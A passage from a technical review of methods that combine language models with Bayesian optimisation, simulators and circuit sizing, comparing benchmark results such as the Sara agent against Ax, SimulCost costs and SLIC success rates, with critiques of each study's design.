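2. A GP fits the results.
3. The language model reads the history and its own earlier reasoning, then names a point or a range for each input, with a confidence between 0 and 1.
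4. The program raises the GP's mean in and around that region and leaves the error bars unchanged.
5. Expected improvement chooses the next experiment, and the loop returns to step 2.

The shift in step 4 is

$$\mu_\lambda(x) = \mu(x) + \lambda \sum_{g} a_g\, k(x, x_g),$$

where the $x_g$ are points spread over the region, the $a_g$ are their weights and $k$ is the GP's covariance. The program sets $\lambda$ so that the region's average prediction rises by the stated confidence times its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.3 and the confidence is 0.8, the average rises by 0.24. After several runs in the region have cut the standard deviation to 0.02, the same confidence raises it by only 0.016, so the data gradually override the language model.

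The team tested the method on four public datasets: lipid nanoparticles for drug delivery, 3D-printed structures, concrete mixtures and the settings of a chromatography machine. The baselines were a plain GP search and a version of LLAMBO that started from the same two suggested points. Over five runs per task, the new method had the best final results on all four, though the plain GP did reasonably well on the printed structures, which have only four inputs.

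The team then used the method in the laboratory to choose electrolytes for an iron-chromium flow battery. It reached 90% of the best observed value within six iterations, while both baselines needed more than ten. No public dataset exists for this system, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

The method comes with a regret bound, but the proof covers a simpler version in which the language model states a single fixed preference at the start. The bound depends on $B_0$, which measures how complicated the true function is under the kernel. A misleading preference raises $B_0$ by a fixed amount, while a helpful one is supposed to lower it to $B_0\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ measures how well the preference agrees with the function. With $c = 0.6$, $B_0$ would fall by 20%. This reduction can't hold for every strength of shift, because a very weak shift in the right direction changes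 almost nothing.

### Feeding a language model's embeddings to a Gaussian process

A molecule or a written recipe has no obvious numerical coordinates for a GP to use. A language model can supply them, because it turns any text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the network. The loop is short:

1. Write each candidate as text and record its embedding $\phi(x)$.
2. Fit a GP with the kernel $k(x, x') = k_0(\phi(x), \phi(x'))$, where $k_0$ is an ordinary kernel.
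3. Choose the next candidate with the usual acquisition function.
4. Run it, add the result and return to step 2.

The GP produces both the prediction and the error bar. The language model's knowledge affects them only through which candidates the GP treats as similar, so one good result raises the predictions for candidates with similar embeddings.

An embedding can have thousands of coordinates, and twenty results are too few for a GP to identify which ones matter. The design therefore works only if the embeddings already place candidates with similar results close together. Kristiadi and colleagues tested this design on molecules in 2024. Brunzema and colleagues cite that work as evidence that language models' own uncertainty can be poorly calibrated in molecular searches, which is a reason to take the error bars from the GP. They also describe a 2025 method by Ranković and colleagues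 that trains the embeddings to make the observed results more probable under the GP, and another method that treats the language model's predictions as inaccurate experiments and combines them with real ones in a single surrogate.

### An agent that uses Bayesian optimisation as a tool

In the designs above, the researchers fix in advance when the language model speaks and what happens to its answer. Brunzema and colleagues instead let an agent, called Sara, run the search with the help of a Bayesian optimisation program, lenz:

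1. Sara reads the task description and sets the inputs, their ranges, the objective and any constraints.
2. She (the researchers' pronoun) queries lenz as often as she likes, for candidates, for predictions at points of her own, or for a check of how well the GP predicts held-out results.
3. She may narrow the ranges, switch the acquisition function or change the objective.
4. She states a reason and commits to a point, which may be lenz's suggestion or her own.
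5. The experiment runs, lenz records the result, and the loop returns to step 2.

Only step 5 uses the experiment budget. The team compared Sara, running on Claude Opus 4.8, with three main baselines: Ax, a well-tuned Bayesian optimisation package; a version of LLAMBO that reads past trials and proposes the next point directly; and Centaur, in which a language model is given the internal state of an evolutionary algorithm. The table gives the median final regret over ten runs.

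| Problem | Task description | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann function, 6 inputs | No | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.011 |
| Ackley function, 20 inputs | No | 6.5 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| Buchwald-Hartwig reaction, simulated yield | Yes | 7.4 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 0.34 |
| Grignard reaction, simulated yield | Yes | 7.0 | 36.6 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
| Neural-network tuning, Covertype data | Yes | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 |
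| Neural-network tuning, Dionis data | Yes | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.6 | 2.60 |

Without a description, Sara did about as well as Ax, while the other two language-model methods did much worse. Descriptions helped Sara most on the reactions. LLAMBO also started well there but then stopped improving, because it had no surrogate to refine its first guesses.

However, the researchers modelled their synthetic reaction functions on known chemistry, so the best temperatures and catalyst loadings probably lie roughly where a chemist would expect. They may lie elsewhere in a real laboratory, which would make the advantage smaller.

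An agent can also adapt when its goal changes partway through. In one test, Sara was minimising a model's loss under a limit on computing power when the instructions changed to mapping the whole trade-off between loss and computing power. Sara made computing power a second objective, switched to a suitable acquisition function and kept all the earlier results.

Brunzema and colleagues offer no guarantee like Chang and colleagues', and one would be hard to prove because Sara can overrule the GP at any step. Sara's behaviour also depended on the wording of the prompt. Unless it made her responsible for the decisions, she tended to accept every suggestion from lenz, which amounts to ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

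### Equations from the language model, constants from a fit

A language model can also propose a formula. Usually, the model writes an equation with blanks for its constants, a numerical routine fits the constants to the data, and the error is added to the prompt for the next proposal. Suppose a system returns 2, 8 and 18 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If the model proposes $y = ax$, the best fit is $a \approx 5.1$, which misses the last value by 2.6. If it then proposes $y = ax^2$, the routine finds $a = 2$ and the error falls to zero. The language model uses its knowledge of science to choose the form of the equation, and the routine does the arithmetic.

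Pingchuan Ma and colleagues (2024) fitted the constants by simulation, adjusting them until the simulated motion matched the observed motion. This helps when the equation describes something inside a system, such as how a material responds to stretching, but only the motion of the whole system is observable.

Wan and colleagues list a dozen systems that search for equations with a language model. Most leave the constants to an external routine, but LLM4PD's language models also propose the coefficients, and the system returns to choosing terms when the search for coefficients stalls. Some systems add checks on the form of the equation. PiSR scores each candidate for consistent units and physical plausibility as well as fit, and KeplerAgent runs a program that looks for symmetries in the data when the fit is poor.

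The finished equation is itself a surrogate. It takes almost no computing time to evaluate and needs no further calls to the language model, and an engineer can check how it behaves at extreme inputs.

### Calibrating a simulator when the code is known

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's unknown parameters until its output matches real observations. Analysts usually have the simulator's code but can't work out how several parameters will act together. Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, call this a grey-box problem. Their simulator models the development of anal cancer, and its ten unknown parameters are the yearly chances that a precancerous lesion heals, one for each age group. Their method has these steps:

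1. A language model reads the code once and summarises how each parameter should affect the output.
2. It proposes ten values and gives a reason.
3. A separate program runs the simulator and reports the error in each age group.
4. The language model reads the full history and proposes again, for 15 rounds.

The language model, Qwen3.6 27B, ran on a local workstation. The team compared it with BAxUS, a form of Bayesian optimisation for problems with many inputs, and with Nelder-Mead, an older method that moves a small set of trial points towards better results. Each method ran ten times. Without constraints, the language model's median error was about 27 times lower than BAxUS's, after 16 simulator runs instead of 110. Nelder-Mead used an average of 486 runs and did much worse than either.

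The team then required that the chance of healing never rise with age. The language model received this rule as a sentence in its prompt, whereas BAxUS needed a second GP to estimate whether each candidate would satisfy it. The language model and BAxUS now finished with similar errors. Nelder-Mead used almost 22,000 runs, mostly on values that broke the rule, and still finished with a much larger error.

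The lower error without constraints may have little practical value. The fitted chances of healing jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, which makes no clinical sense, yet the simulated cancer rates still matched the data closely.

The language model also received the error in each age group, while BAxUS received only the total error. The separate errors are very informative because each parameter belongs to one age group. With 11 runs and no language model, an analyst could raise the ten parameters one at a time, see how each affects every age group, and calculate a correction. The correction could be repeated with a few more runs. Without a comparison to this method, or a test that hides the parameters' meanings, we can't tell how much the language model's medical knowledge contributed to the 16-run result.

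Each calibration took four to seven times as long as with BAxUS, because the simulator is fast and the language model is slow. If each simulator run took five minutes, 94 fewer runs would save nearly eight hours, and the language model would probably be the faster choice.

### Charging for every simulator run

The number of runs doesn't measure the computing used, because a simulation on a fine grid can take hundreds of times as much computing as the same simulation on a coarse one. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models take this into account. In each task, the model has to choose one numerical setting, such as the grid spacing or the time step, that makes the result accurate enough without wasting computation.

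The benchmark has 12 simulators of fluids, solids and plasmas. For 11 of them, the team calculated the amount of computation from the number of arithmetic operations, so the results don't depend on the computer used. They timed the twelfth, a production plasma code, and reported it separately. The reference method is a simple scan through about 20 settings.

| Mode | Tasks | Successful answers, by model | Cost |
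|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 2,643 | 45–62% | 2 to 6 times the cheapest adequate run found |
| Up to ten tries | 2,304 | 66–81% | About 1.5 to 2.7 times the whole scan |

The language models were therefore more expensive than the scan, even though the costs exclude their failures. GPT-5 had the highest success rate in both modes. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

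A scan from coarse to fine is hard to beat because its early runs need little compute. Suppose each step doubles the resolution and quadruples the compute, and the fourth grid is fine enough. The scan uses 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 units of compute, only a third more than guessing the right grid first time. A guess one step too fine uses 256 units, three times as much as the scan. Cao and colleagues found that the models often chose finer grids than necessary as a safety margin.

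Bayesian optimisation with a GP succeeded about as often as the language models but used more computation. It tends to try extreme settings early, including the finest grid, because they are the most informative. The size of the difference is unclear because Cao and colleagues report conflicting figures. They put the language models' efficiency at 2.13 at the lowest accuracy level, against 1.05 for the GP, where 1 means the same computation as the scan. Elsewhere they report that no language model exceeded 0.86 at any accuracy level.

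Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet examples from earlier tasks raised the success rate of its single guesses by 17–29% but worsened its results when it could try repeatedly, apparently because it stayed close to the settings in the examples.

Another way to avoid these mistakes is to let the language model arrange the work and leave the choice of runs to standard methods. In *OptMetaOpenFOAM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a user describes a flow problem in ordinary language. GPT-4o splits the request into tasks and sets up the simulations in OpenFOAM, a standard fluid simulator. Conventional code spreads the runs over the allowed range, fits a curve or surface to the results, and finds the best point on it.

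In one example, the user asked for the inlet speed at which y+, a measure of whether the grid near a wall is fine enough, would be close to 25. As the speed rose from 8 to 12 metres per second, the simulated y+ rose almost linearly from 22 to 31, and the fitted line gave 9.39 metres per second. In another case, a request of about 200 characters led to a chain of simulations and analyses with more than 2,000 lines of code. The language model makes this work more convenient, but in the first example the optimiser would find the same speed if an engineer had set up the runs by hand.

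### Designing analog circuits

The designer of an analog circuit, such as an amplifier, must choose the width and length of each transistor. A larger transistor may increase the gain but also the power consumption. Simulators predict these effects well, so the difficulty is in searching for good sizes. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* cites ADO-LLM, by Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), as an early example in which a language model proposes designs and an ordinary acquisition function filters them.

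*SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with a circuit simulator and no surrogate. At each turn, the model reads a text description of the circuit, the targets and the latest simulation results. It then picks from a list of changes relative to the current sizes, so it never has to write an exact width. The model succeeds if the gain, power, bandwidth and stability are all no more than 5% from their targets within eight turns.

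The team wanted a small model because chipmakers rarely allow confidential process data to leave their computers. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. Because there were few solved examples to learn from, they had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, alter circuits without a target, then treated the best performance in each attempt as if it had been the target. After fine-tuning on these examples, the small model was trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, which tested several changes from the same starting point at each turn.

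| Method | Success, circuit types seen in training | Success, new circuit types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 90.6% | 86.2% |
| SLIC, 4-billion-parameter model | 87.1% | 70.6% |
| TuRBO, Bayesian optimisation in a moving local region | 61.6% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| Small model after fine-tuning only | 26.5% | 19.9% |

Zewe (2026), in the MIT news article *AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster*, describes the small model as equal to or better than a frontier model. That was true after four turns, when the small model had solved 74.9% of the tasks on familiar circuit types and GPT-6 Astra, a prompted general-purpose model, had solved 67.1%. After eight turns, GPT-6 Astra was ahead.

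The comparison with TuRBO is uneven. TuRBO had 192 simulator calls for each circuit type, which averages eight per task for the familiar types, with 24 tasks each, but fewer than five for the new types, with 40 each. The language models also receive a description of the circuit, which a numerical optimiser can't use. SLIC's training took about 39 hours on two high-end graphics cards and used many simulator calls that aren't counted in its test budget.

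Training can be worthwhile if the skill carries over to other circuits and manufacturing processes. A version of the model trained on a simplified process with 65-nanometre features solved 61.9–71.0% of the tasks on new circuit types in five other processes, compared with 72.6% in the process it was trained on. With data from a real commercial process, the model in the table solved 49.9%. More turns helped, and with 32 turns the best success rate on new circuit types in the training process was 83.2%.

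### Does the language model add anything?

A system with a GP or simulator inside might work well whatever the language model does, so the cleanest check is to replace the language model's contribution with noise. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* did this on the chromatography task by replacing the suggested regions with random ones of the same size and confidence. This slowed the search, so the suggestions carried useful information. To rule out good first guesses as the reason the method worked, the paper also started it from the same spread-out points as the plain GP. The experiment covers only one task, and the model may have been trained on its public dataset.

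When Brunzema and colleagues removed the task description, Sara converged about as fast as Ax. With the description, its early regret was lower and its final result was often better. The description also changed how Sara used lenz. With it, Sara soon requested candidates within narrow ranges and then close to the best point so far, whereas without it, Sara kept accepting general suggestions for much longer.

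This shows that the text matters, but not that the search needs an agent. Perhaps a language model could read the description once, choose starting points and sensible ranges, and leave the rest to Ax, which had neither in the main comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that a conventional optimiser did better when it started from a language model's guesses, so the agent may add less than the table suggests.

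Cao and colleagues found that starting a conventional search from a language model's guess raised the success rate by 8.6% but doubled the computation. The guesses were too cautious, so the search began with computationally heavy runs.

Hiding the names is another common test, but Brunzema and colleagues found that it can easily fail. Their early versions of Sara and LLAMBO solved the Ackley function in one attempt because its minimum lies at the centre of the range. They therefore renamed the inputs, moved the minimum and hid the name of the problem. Even so, when they removed lenz's predictions and suggestions, Sara recognised some functions from the values they returned, as its written reasoning showed, and its search then sped up.

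The model may also have worked out the formula in the full system, although the researchers saw no sign of this in Sara's reasoning. On the Ackley function with 20 inputs, Sara running on GPT-5.5 had a median regret of 0.78, compared with 6.5 for Ax and 7.4 for Sara running on Claude. A quarter of the GPT-5.5 runs ended below 0.006, which would be surprising for a search that began with no information unless the model had worked out the formula.

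Sara couldn't recognise functions drawn at random from a GP, and did clearly better with lenz than without it on those with 12 and 16 inputs. The surrogate therefore contributes a lot when the language model has no relevant knowledge.

The choice of language model also matters, though less than might be expected. On the Ackley function with ten inputs, where success depended on using lenz well, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than larger models. Differences between models were smaller on the tasks with descriptions. Extra reasoning had little effect, and on one reaction Sara's first guesses were better with reasoning switched off.

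### Having the language model write the code

Alternatively, the language model can write an ordinary program that does the searching. In *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems*, Kumar, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on six problems in which a simulation contains random events, such as customer demand. The models received written descriptions of the problems and had to write both the simulation and the search. The team ran the code and compared the answers with those of SimOpt, a library of standard problems and solvers.

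Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with nearly optimal answers on five of the six problems. Much of the variation came from how well each model narrowed the search. One problem is to find the largest rating gap that a chess site should allow between opponents, to keep games fair and waits short. Each program could call the simulation 1,000 times. The program from OpenAI's o1 searched only gaps up to 300 points and did better than those that spread their calls over the full range of 2,400. The language models in the systems above also supply knowledge of where to search, but here the model supplies it once and the rest is ordinary computation.

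The simulations the models wrote were less reliable than the searches. On a problem about ordering stock from a cheap slow supplier and an expensive fast one, GPT-4o and o1 mishandled deliveries and backorders, and their programs returned absurd costs. On a problem about when an iron mine should produce and sell, each of the five models wrote a different simulation, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't compare the profits. A more capable model would make fewer such errors, but a user without a trusted simulator can't easily spot the ones that remain.

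When a trusted simulator exists, it is much safer for the language model to write only the search, because every result then comes from the simulator itself. For tuning numerical settings, Cao and colleagues recommend that the model call a scanning routine instead of choosing each run. A tested routine is also better than an improvised one. Without lenz's predictions, Sara improvised search methods, including simple local models and occasionally a complete Bayesian optimiser in plain Python, but these fell behind the full system as the number of inputs grew.
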